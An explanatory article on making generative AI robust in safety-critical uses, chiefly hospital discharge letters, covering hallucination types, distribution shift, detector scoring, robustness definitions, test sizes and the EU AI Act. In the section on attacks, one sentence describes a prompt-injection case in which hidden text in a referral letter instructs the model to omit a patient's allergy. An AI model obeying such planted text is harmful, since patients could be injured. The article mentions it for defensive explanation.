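# Making generative AI robust in safety-critical applications: hallucination detection and distribution shift

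## Where generative models are used and their errors can injure people

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces text, images or actions by sampling from a probability distribution learned from examples. ChatGPT runs on such models, as do image generators and some of the software that controls robots. People now use them in safety-critical applications, where a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage. For instance, hospitals use them to draft clinical notes, and a wrong drug dose in a note can harm the patient.

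To engineers, a robust model is roughly one whose errors stay within a stated limit when conditions change. Much of the difficulty comes from hallucination, a false or unsupported output presented without sign of doubt, and from distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts using evidence published before December 2025, concluded that current techniques reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

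### How a language model produces text

A large language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). The model turns each token of the text so far, including the user's prompt, into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list by mixing in information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that matter most for the current position. Researchers call the updated lists hidden states. In Meta's Llama 3 models, a hidden state can be 4,096 numbers long. Users never see hidden states, but whoever runs the model can record them, and some methods for catching errors depend on these records.

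From the latest hidden state the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Krishnamurthy gives a toy case with the prompt "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words, in which "cat" scores 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. The formula then yields these probabilities:

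| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(The review gives 0.90 and 0.46 for "cat" at temperatures 0.5 and 2, which do not match the formula.) The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token until it draws one that marks the end. A low temperature makes the most likely token more likely to be drawn, and at temperature 0 the software always takes that token. If a wrong token enters the text, every later token depends on it.

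The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over between 1 and 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's figures, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.66 and "car" 0.10, the penalty is about 0.42 if the next word was "cat" and about 2.3 if it was "car". The calculation doesn't include whether a sentence is true, so a false sentence that many people have written gets a high probability for the same reason a true one does.

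Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative answers, a second model is trained to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In a newer variant, a program such as a maths checker or a software test scores the answers instead. Krishnamurthy points out that a checking program suppresses false claims directly, while human feedback does so only through the raters' judgement. Such programs suit maths and computer code, but it is much harder to write one that can check whether a patient's cough had improved by Tuesday.

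Many recent models also write intermediate steps before they answer, and they sample these steps token by token, just as they sample the answer. The product that a hospital buys usually includes the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, a search function, and an interface.

Image generators also make random draws shaped by training. Most current ones are diffusion models, which *Generative AI Agents in Autonomous Machines* (Jabbour and Janapa Reddi, 2024) describes. During training, developers add random noise to real images step by step, and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and gradually removes the predicted noise, usually guided by a text description. Models that control robots turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" into a planned movement. Some generate the movement as a sequence of tokens, and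 others use diffusion.

### Medicine, scanners and machines

Clinical documentation is the most widespread use. In January 2026, NHS England announced a registry of 19 suppliers whose tools transcribe conversations between clinicians and patients and draft a summary (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*). In June, it announced that 505,000 staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant, with rollout expected by October 2026 (*500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*). The likely uses it listed include drafting letters and helping ward clerks with patient discharge.

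In medical imaging, models help reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. Magnetic resonance scans are slow, and patients move during them. Taking only a fraction of the usual measurements shortens the scan, and a model can fill in the rest from what it has learned about how bodies look. Scanner makers already sell reconstruction software built on neural networks, and researchers are testing diffusion models for this too. But the model can replace a small tumour with normal-looking tissue, or add a structure that the patient does not have.

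Planning for robots and vehicles is at an earlier stage. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi survey systems that use language models to break an instruction into steps, and diffusion models to plot the path of a mechanical arm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Gemini Robotics, GR00T N1 and OpenVLA among current robotics models, but judges that AI systems could not yet do basic physical work such as housework. Jabbour and Janapa Reddi distinguish agents that act on the physical world from those confined to text and images, whose risks they consider generally not physical. This distinction is too simple for medicine, where a nurse may give a drug because of the text in a discharge letter.

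### A discharge summary with drug doses

A system for drafting discharge summaries, for example, collects the doctors' and nurses' notes when a patient is ready to leave hospital and passes them to a language model. The model drafts a letter to the family doctor with the diagnosis, the treatment and a list of drugs and doses. A hospital doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system much like this inside the records system of a Dutch academic hospital. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 0. The model received laboratory results and vital signs only if someone had mentioned them in a note. For the evaluation, the team switched off editing and asked clinicians to rate 292 drafts against doctors' own summaries. In routine use, the hospital now requires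 doctors to review and edit each draft.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman with heart failure is going home on bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. Her dose, 1.25 mg, appears only on the drug chart, which the system does not pass to the model. The notes mention only that the team restarted bisoprolol. In the letters the model learned from, a number nearly always follows the drug's name, so it is likely to write one here. If each dose is a single token, the model might assign probabilities of 0.55 to 5 mg, 0.25 to 2.5 mg, 0.12 to 1.25 mg and 0.08 to 10 mg. At temperature 1 the dose will vary between drafts, while at temperature 0 every draft will give 5 mg, four times the right dose.

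The other failure can occur when the patient population changes. Suppose developers adapted the model on records from adult wards, and the hospital later uses it in the children's ward. A two-year-old weighing 12 kg is going home with paracetamol. At about 15 mg per kilogram, a single dose should be roughly 180 mg. The draft letter reads as smoothly as any other, but it gives the dose as 1 g four times a day, which is normal for an adult and more than five times too much for this child. Repeated doses of that size could damage the child's liver. The child's record is an out-of-distribution input, one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce.

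Both cases are invented, but real drafts get the same kinds of detail wrong. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* lists medication doses among the details that clinicians frequently correct in notes drafted from recorded conversations. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger and colleagues (2025) had a model write 25 German summaries. A third of them gave the wrong age for the patient, although the model had the dates of birth and discharge. Such an error matters for any drug whose dose depends on age. Mehri and colleagues left it to later work to study how a patient's age or sex affects the drafts.

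A draft can also harm patients by leaving out information. In one case from *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, the doctor had lowered the dose of one blood-pressure drug, stopped two others and prescribed blood thinners, but the simpler of the two models tested produced discharge instructions that mentioned no medication. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* calls this kind of mistake an error of omission, as opposed to an error of commission, in which the text invents something or contradicts the record.

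### Detectors and how to score them

A detector scores each input or output by how risky it looks, and the system flags everything that scores above a threshold set by the operator. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, which tested models on reports of stroke treatment, proposes a similar method that treats low confidence as high risk. Each generated statement would get a confidence score, and the system would flag or suppress statements that score below a set level. A detector that scores statements one by one cannot detect that a warning is missing from the draft.

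A detector can miss a wrong output or raise a false alarm on a correct one. Suppose the discharge system writes 1,000 lines with doses and 20 of them are wrong. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags 16 of the wrong lines and 98 of the 980 correct ones. It misses 4 errors, and about one in seven of the 114 flags a doctor has to check is a real error. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 might catch 19 of the 20 errors but would also raise 294 false alarms. Only about one flag in sixteen would then be real, and a busy doctor may stop reading them carefully. The right threshold therefore depends on how bad a miss would be and how much checking the staff can do.

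Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct outputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a random wrong output a higher risk score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two wrong dose lines have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong line scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct line, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

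AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so on a ward where errors are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, as in the example with 1,000 lines. It also gives every error the same weight, whether the wrong dose is of a mild laxative or of insulin.

### Where a check can act

The earliest check is on the input, before the model writes anything. Software can compare the incoming record with the training records and stop if, for example, the new record is for a two-year-old and the training records are all for adults. In *Why Generative AI Fails*, Gorbunova applies reliability engineering to generative models and compares a model working outside its training data to a machine running beyond its design tolerance.

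During generation, a detector can read the token probabilities and hidden states, or have the model write several drafts and compare them. The probabilities would show that the model had no firm basis for 5 mg in the bisoprolol line. They might not reveal a problem in the paracetamol line, because the adult dose is so common that the model could assign it a probability close to 1.

A program can check the completed draft against the drug chart or a rule, such as a maximum dose per kilogram of body weight. Gorbunova compares these checks to the sensors that monitor a physical plant for abnormal readings. If the draft fails a check, the system can withhold it, generate a new one, or mark the line for the doctor.

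The last safeguard is human review, on which most hospitals now rely. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well it works. One of the study's 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who each worked from that draft, five removed the false entry and the least experienced left it in. One invented entry is far too little to estimate a rate from, but it shows that a doctor can miss a false statement even while responsible for checking for one.

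A reviewer's ability to catch errors also depends on which records they can see. The clinicians who rated the Dutch summaries reported no hallucinations, but they didn't have the full patient record. They could have noticed an invented dose only if it looked implausible or contradicted the doctor's own summary. For a 78-year-old on bisoprolol, 5 mg looks ordinary. An input check wouldn't flag her, because nothing about her is unusual, and a maximum-dose rule wouldn't flag the dose. Of the checks described here, only a comparison with the drug chart would show whether she was prescribed that dose.

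## What robustness means when the inputs change

To test whether a discharge system is robust, testers must first state which errors count, how many they will tolerate and which conditions the claim of robustness covers. Machine-learning researchers have a standard formula for this when a model sorts inputs into categories, but generated text needs a broader version.

### From one right label to many right letters

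A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, for instance "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Each image x has one right label y. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to the classifier's answer f(x), in the simplest case 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The expected loss is the average penalty over the images that some source, such as a hospital, produces. A robustness claim covers several possible sources, and the number that matters is the expected loss under the worst of them:

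R(f) = max over Q in U of E_Q[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here Q is a probability distribution over images and labels, E_Q is the average over cases from Q, and U is the set of distributions that the claim covers. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of images at a university hospital, 3% at a district hospital and 9% at a clinic with an old portable scanner. If U contains all three, R is 9%. Adding blends of the three sites to U doesn't change R, because a blend's error rate is a weighted average of the three rates and cannot exceed 9%. If the developer leaves the clinic out of U, R falls to 3% even though the classifier is the same. In distributionally robust optimisation, developers train a model to minimise R instead of the ordinary average error. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers report whether they used such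 a method.

A discharge letter has no single right label. "Bisoprolol 1.25 mg once daily" and "one 1.25 mg bisoprolol tablet every morning" are both correct. A letter can also be right about the diagnosis and wrong about one dose, and a tenfold overdose of insulin matters far more than a misspelt street name. The model may also decline to fill in a dose and leave it to the doctor. An adapted formula has to allow for all of this:

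R(G) = max over Q in U of E_Q[ E_G[ L(x, r, y) ] ] ≤ ε

L(x, r, y) = c(x) if the model abstains, and Σₖ wₖ mₖ(x, r, y) if it answers

- G is the generative model with its settings, including the temperature.
- x is the input, in this case the clinical notes.
- r is the set of facts that decide whether a letter is right. It includes the drug chart, even if the model never receives it.
- y is the letter. E_G averages over the model's random draws, since G can write different letters from the same notes.
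- mₖ is the number of errors of type k in the letter, counting omissions, and wₖ is the severity weight of that type.
- c(x) is the cost of abstaining, such as the time a doctor needs to write the letter by hand.
- U is the stated range of conditions, and ε is the stated limit.

A letter without errors has a loss of zero, however it is worded. Suppose clinicians give a doubled dose of bisoprolol a weight of 2, a fourfold dose 10 and an eightfold dose 30. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the expected loss on the bisoprolol line at temperature 1 is 0.25 × 2 + 0.55 × 10 + 0.08 × 30 = 8.4. At temperature 0, where the model always writes the fourfold dose, it is 10. If leaving the dose to the doctor has a loss of 0.5, abstaining is much better at either temperature.

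The weights are a judgement about harm, and two hospitals could reasonably choose different ones. Averaging also lets a developer offset a rare fatal error by fixing enough trivial ones, such as typos. If a fatal error has a weight of 1,000 and a trivial error has a weight of 1, one fatal error in 100,000 letters adds 0.01 to the average loss, the same as one trivial error in every 100 letters. A separate, much stricter limit on the most serious class of errors prevents this offsetting.

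Measuring an error rate also requires a way to identify errors. Chen (2026), in *Computational Safety for Generative AI*, points out that evaluators usually cannot define a harmful output mathematically, so they rely on a judge function that labels each input-output pair 0 or 1. The judge may be a keyword rule, which often fails where context matters, or another AI model, which can be biased or hallucinate. A strict error limit can be impossible to verify even with a fairly good judge. Suppose 0.1% of letters contain a serious error, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the correct letters. The measured error rate will be about 1.1%, and nearly all of the flagged letters will be correct.

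### Accuracy, calibration, attacks and safety

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines accuracy and robustness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The definitions come from an international standard. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values, and robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that the two can conflict. For example, one model might have an error rate of 1% at the hospital that tested it and 9% elsewhere, while another has rates of 4% and 5%. If the limit is 6%, only the second model is robust, even though it is less accurate at the test hospital.

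A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every dose and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but three in ten of its doses are still wrong. A robust model need not state any confidence. Calibration can also fail when the inputs change. On the children's ward, for example, the same model might still state 70% confidence but get only 30% of doses right.

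Resistance to deliberate attack concerns an opponent who searches for the input that does the most damage. Oesterling and colleagues describe the usual research setting as one in which the attacker makes small, unnoticeable changes to an input. In the formula, the maximum then moves inside the average:

E_P[ max over x′ near x of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

An attacker picks the worst variant x′ of each case, whereas under distribution shift the mix of cases changes without anyone targeting the model's weak points. A model may cope with ordinary scanner noise and still fail on noise an attacker computed for it. In a hospital, an attacker might hide text in a referral letter that instructs the model to leave out an allergy. An example of distribution shift is a two-year-old arriving on a ward whose software was trained on data from adults. Developers defend against the two problems with different methods,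 so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other.

Safety is a property of the whole system in which a model is used. NIST describes a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A system can be safe even when its drafting model makes many mistakes, if a pharmacist compares every dose with the drug chart. It can also be unsafe despite a very robust model, for example if other software attaches the model's letters to the wrong patients.

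### Trying the definition on three models

A model that abstains on every case has a loss of c(x) each time, so it gets a perfect score if the developer sets c(x) to zero. If c(x) is 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the model fails. The right value depends on the setting. On a quiet ward, a doctor can write the letter later, but in an emergency department, where a nurse needs the dose now, abstaining may do as much harm as an error. A developer can also cap the abstention rate under every distribution in U. Such a cap would catch a model that answers for all adults and refuses all children, even if children make up only 1% of the patients and the overall abstention rate is low.

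Suppose a model repeats the same mistake, such as the fourfold bisoprolol dose, in every rewording of the notes that the hospital tries. Under a literal reading of "maintain its level of performance", this model would be robust because its level never changes. The adapted formula, which compares each letter with the drug chart, assigns it a loss of 10 every time. An engineer who checks only whether the answers stay the same is measuring consistency and would miss the mistake.

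A model can also have a low average error rate but fail often for a rare group. Suppose dialysis patients make up 1% of a hospital's patients, and their doses often differ from usual doses. The model makes a serious error in 40% of their letters and in 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 0.9%, which meets a limit of 1%. If U includes dialysis patients as a separate distribution, R is 40% and the model fails.

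This only works if somebody thinks of the group beforehand. Having U include every possible group that makes up at least 1% of patients would be too strict, because a critic could fill a group almost entirely with the letters that went wrong. That group's error rate would be about 90%, and hardly any useful model would pass. A workable compromise is to include groups that staff can identify from the record before the model runs, for instance by age, kidney function or language.

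### Three ways in which the data can change

A joint distribution of inputs x and right answers y splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

The term P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given the answer. Researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, when a model moves from adult wards to the children's ward, the patients differ, but the correct dose for a 12 kg child does not change. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. They trace such shifts to sensor or software faults, conditions outside the expected range (such as heavier fog), and sampling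 bias. Sampling bias is hard to avoid in safety-critical work because some cases are too dangerous or expensive to collect.

In label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, P(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose that, year-round, fever occurs in 80% of patients with influenza and 10% of those without it. In summer, when 1% of arrivals have influenza, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.008/(0.008 + 0.099), or about 7%. In January, when 10% have it, the probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. A model that learned from summer records to write "influenza unlikely" for patients with a fever would be wrong for almost half of them in January.

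In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) itself changes. If a hospital switches to a different standard blood thinner after hip operations, the correct letter for the same notes is now different. Every input still looks familiar, so software that monitors only the inputs won't detect the change.

Real changes often mix these kinds. Hodge and colleagues list a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit among the causes of covariate shift, but it also changes what a number means. A reading of 40 is a hot day in Celsius and a cold one in Fahrenheit. A similar error on the children's ward would be entering a weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms. The 12 kg child weighs about 26 pounds, and a model that reads this as 26 kg would suggest a paracetamol dose of 390 mg instead of 180 mg. The number alone would not look strange, because 26 kg is an ordinary weight for an older child.

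Hodge and colleagues also distinguish the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which developers promise safe operation, from the part of that domain the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it, either because it saw too few pictures of the sign or because of choices developers made during training. By the same reasoning, the two-year-old is outside the domain if the supplier sold the discharge system for adults only. If the supplier sold it for the whole hospital, she is inside the domain but outside what the model learned, and the supplier's claim of robustness is false.

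### Whether "out of distribution" still means anything for web-trained models

The developers of a small classifier can count what is in its training set. Large language models learn mostly from web text, and the companies that build the leading ones seldom publish a full list of sources. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile for its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* names this lack of visibility as one reason risks are hard to estimate.

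The term "out of distribution" arguably loses its meaning for generative models trained on web text. A hospital cannot check whether the training text contained anything like a given record. Web text covers nearly every subject, so almost any question resembles something in it. Even full access to the training text might not help much, because rarity predicts errors poorly. A model can handle a sentence nobody has written before, such as one about a purple giraffe on a bicycle, and it can repeat a medical myth that appears on thousands of pages.

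But some subjects that appear on the web are very rare there. Suppose 2,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each discuss a certain metabolic disease. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is one token in 5 million, and text about more common diseases with similar symptoms may far outweigh it. A model whose training data covers every topic can therefore still have seen very little about a particular patient's disease.

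A model's training data cannot include events that happen after training ends, however much web text it contains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moved the start of many duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Without a search function, a model whose training data ended in early 2026 would probably give the old date. A model can miss a drug recall or a new dosing guideline in the same way, with worse consequences.

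Hospital records are mostly private. Medical textbooks and journals show a model how doctors write for publication, but a ward's own notes contain local abbreviations, copied fragments and half-finished lists that few people outside the hospital see. New sensors pose a similar problem, because a scanner released next year may produce a kind of noise that appears in no earlier image, however many older scans the model has processed.

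Web-trained models therefore still receive unfamiliar inputs, and the argument is wrong to deny it. The argument is much stronger as a claim about measurement, because a hospital cannot calculate how far a record lies from training data it has never seen. The hospital can instead compare new records with its own test records. If it tested the system on 2,000 adult records, it can establish that a two-year-old's record is unlike any of them without knowing what the supplier's model was trained on. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs can use the same test records as its reference.

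### How many cases a robustness claim needs

Suppose the true rate of serious errors is p and a hospital tests n independent cases. The chance that all of them turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, n cases would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. If one of the n cases fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

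| Limit on the error rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |

If a doctor needs five minutes to compare a letter with the full record, checking 300,000 letters takes 25,000 hours, or more than 15 working years. An automatic judge is faster but misses some errors. If it catches 80% of errors and finds none in n cases, the bound on the error rate is 3/(0.8n), so the hospital needs 375,000 cases to get the same bound. The 292 Dutch drafts without a reported hallucination would bound the rate at about 1% if the drafts were independent and the clinicians had been able to recognise every hallucination. The clinicians could not do so because they lacked the full patient record, so the real bound is weaker.

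It is also easy to count cases that aren't independent. Rerunning the same notes at temperature 0 adds no information, and 300 letters about each of 1,000 patients are not 300,000 independent cases. After a model update, the hospital has to start the count again unless it has another reason to believe the new version is at least as good.

The bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose 1% of the 300,000 test letters, or 3,000, were for children, and all of them were clean. The bound for children alone is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the system moves to a children's hospital, the claim of 1 in 100,000 no longer holds, and a rate a hundred times higher would be consistent with the test. If the test included no children, it sets no bound for them. More generally, if no kind of case becomes more than B times as common as it was in the test, and the right answers and the model stay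 the same, the bound grows by at most a factor of B. Conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from held-out cases, relies on a similar assumption that new cases resemble the old ones.

A claim about the worst distribution in U requires even more data, because each distribution needs its own test. Suppose a hospital lists 20 patient groups and wants 95% confidence that all 20 bounds hold. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises each bound from 3/n to about 6/n. A limit of 1 in 100,000 then takes about 600,000 clean cases per group, or 12 million in total. Few hospitals could collect that many, so direct testing can support a loose limit for many groups or a strict one for common cases, but hardly ever a strict limit for rare groups.

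An ISO/IEC draft standard on the robustness of neural networks presents statistical methods as a complement to formal ones. Formal methods can prove that a network keeps its performance under small local variations of an input, but they need a precise description of those variations. That description is easier to write for changes in an image's brightness than for the ways a nurse might phrase a note.

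### What the law and the standards require

The EU's AI Act is the main binding text. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. Paragraph 5 separately covers attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

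Article 15 does not specify the formula's set U, loss or limit ε. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to declare a level of robustness. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the aai-institute's engineering guidance on the Act, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. One advantage of a vague standard is that a regulator can demand more of a system that doses insulin than of one that sorts job applications. But until technical standards supply the missing details, two providers can test against very different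 conditions and both claim compliance.

NIST's voluntary generative AI profile lists 12 risks, and robustness is not among them. The closest is confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination, which it defines as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". Its example is a false summary of patient information that leads doctors to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Poor performance for particular groups or languages, as with the dialysis patients, is listed under harmful bias, and attacks are listed under information security. A hospital that used only this list would have to work out what robustness means from several entries.

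The profile supplements the 2023 framework, which NIST is now revising. That framework goes further than Article 15 by extending robustness to uses nobody anticipated, so that a system in an unexpected setting should still minimise harm to people. No finite test can demonstrate this, though a system that stops and calls a doctor when a record looks unfamiliar comes closer to it. NIST's suggestions for applying the framework also include comparing performance before and after deployment, which is how a hospital would notice that a bound from its original test no longer applies.

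Article 15 does not apply yet. Under the July 2026 regulation, its duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices, toys and lifts as examples. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

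Even after 2028, some medical systems and machines may never fall directly under Article 15. The regulation lets the Commission limit the requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases. For machinery, which includes many robots, the European Union moved the requirements from the AI Act to its machinery law, where the Commission must add equivalent ones by 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So if a private hospital starts using an old, unchanged system for a new group of patients, that would not by itself bring the system under the Act.

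## What counts as a hallucination and why models produce them

A hospital that wants to limit hallucinations in its discharge letters has to decide which statements count as hallucinations. Researchers define the term in several ways, and the same batch of letters can have very different hallucination rates depending on the definition.

### Unfaithful, untrue or overconfident

Early research on text generation used "hallucination" for output that did not match a source text, such as a summary that misreported an article. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if the ward notes record that doctors stopped ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, a letter that tells the patient to keep taking it contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the notes don't mention allergies, a letter that says "no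 known allergies" contains an extrinsic one. A reviewer can find the first error by comparing the letter with the notes, but has to ask the patient or check another record to learn whether the allergy claim is true.

Whether a statement is faithful to its source is separate from whether it is true. If the model guesses 1.25 mg for the bisoprolol patient, the dose is right but nothing in the notes supports it. If a nurse mistypes a dose in the notes and the model copies it, the letter is faithful to the notes but wrong. Many researchers now check output against the facts rather than a source, and some count an error as a hallucination only if the model states it without expressing doubt.

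Suppose a hospital checks 100 dose lines. Four contradict the notes and are wrong. In eight, the model supplied a dose that the notes don't contain, and two of these happen to be right. In five, it copied a typo from the notes. That makes 15 wrong lines, and 7 of them include a remark such as "please confirm".

| What the hospital counts | Lines out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful to the notes | 12 |
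| Untrue | 15 |
| Untrue and stated without doubt | 8 |
| Untrue or unsupported, and stated without doubt | 10 |

The last row is the most useful for safety because, unlike a line marked "please confirm", a wrong dose stated plainly doesn't prompt the doctor to check it. The two lucky guesses belong in the count because the same guessing will produce a wrong dose for another patient. Lines marked as doubtful still need their own penalty, as abstentions do.

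*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, all on text models and from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 40% counted any factual error as a hallucination, regardless of the confidence the model expressed. Another 35% counted only confident or plausible errors, 21% counted output unfaithful to a source, and 4% counted output that contradicts itself. A model with a reported hallucination rate of 15% in one paper may therefore be as good as a model with a reported rate of 8% in another.

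The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The sample is small and self-selected, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. But the audit found a similar pattern, with only 23% of the papers both defining hallucination as some kind of factual error and treating its detection as a different task from estimating uncertainty.

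### "Confabulation" and the re-elicitation test

Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation", which doctors use for false memories that a patient reports sincerely, often after brain damage. But it now has at least three meanings in AI. NIST uses it for hallucination in general. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) uses it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily when the model answers the same question again. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Yarin Gal) with that one, use it for errors that no rewording fixes.

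Plainer terms avoid the clash. An unstable error changes when someone samples the same question again, and a consistent error stays the same. A recoverable error turns into the right answer under some rewording, instruction or sampling setting that adds no information. An unrecoverable error survives every variation that the testers try. The two distinctions cross, as these invented cases show:

| | Recoverable | Unrecoverable |
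|---|---|---|
| **Unstable** | Asked in a long, rambling sentence for the drug that reverses heparin, a blood thinner, the model names a different wrong drug each time. Asked briefly, it gives the right one, protamine. | Asked for the birth date of a little-known surgeon, the model gives a new date each time. None is right in any wording. |
| **Consistent** | Asked how to reverse heparin in a patient who used to take warfarin, the model always answers vitamin K, which reverses warfarin. When the question mentions warfarin first, it answers protamine. | Asked when the EU's duties for high-risk AI start, a model trained before July 2026 gives the old date, August 2026, in every wording. |

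Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for the errors in the top row, while Kim and colleagues use it for those in the right-hand column. The surgeon's birth date fits both meanings, and the confusion of heparin with warfarin fits neither. The kind of error affects which safeguard can work. Comparing several answers to the same question can expose an unstable error but will miss a consistent one. Rewording the question may correct a recoverable error, but an unrecoverable one usually requires information from outside the model.

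Kim and colleagues sort errors with what they call a re-elicitation test. They took trivia questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked each again in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If any combination produced the right answer, they labelled the error a "semantic illusion", or recoverable error. If every answer was wrong and none expressed doubt, they labelled it a confabulation. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, both small by current standards. With instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least once.

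About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed with labels based on all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. More paraphrases can only move an error from unrecoverable to recoverable, so the unrecoverable share is an upper limit on what the model cannot retrieve.

However, a model can pass this test by luck rather than knowledge. In the bisoprolol example at temperature 1, the model has a 0.12 chance of guessing the right dose. A tester who draws ten drafts therefore has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of seeing the right dose at least once, and the error would then count as recoverable. Kim and colleagues recommend a low temperature or none for labelling, which makes such lucky guesses rarer.

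Recoverable errors are also hard to correct without already knowing the answer. For the typical recoverable question, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the variations and Llama on 13%. A doctor who tried ten wordings would see mostly wrong answers and have no obvious way to pick out the right one.

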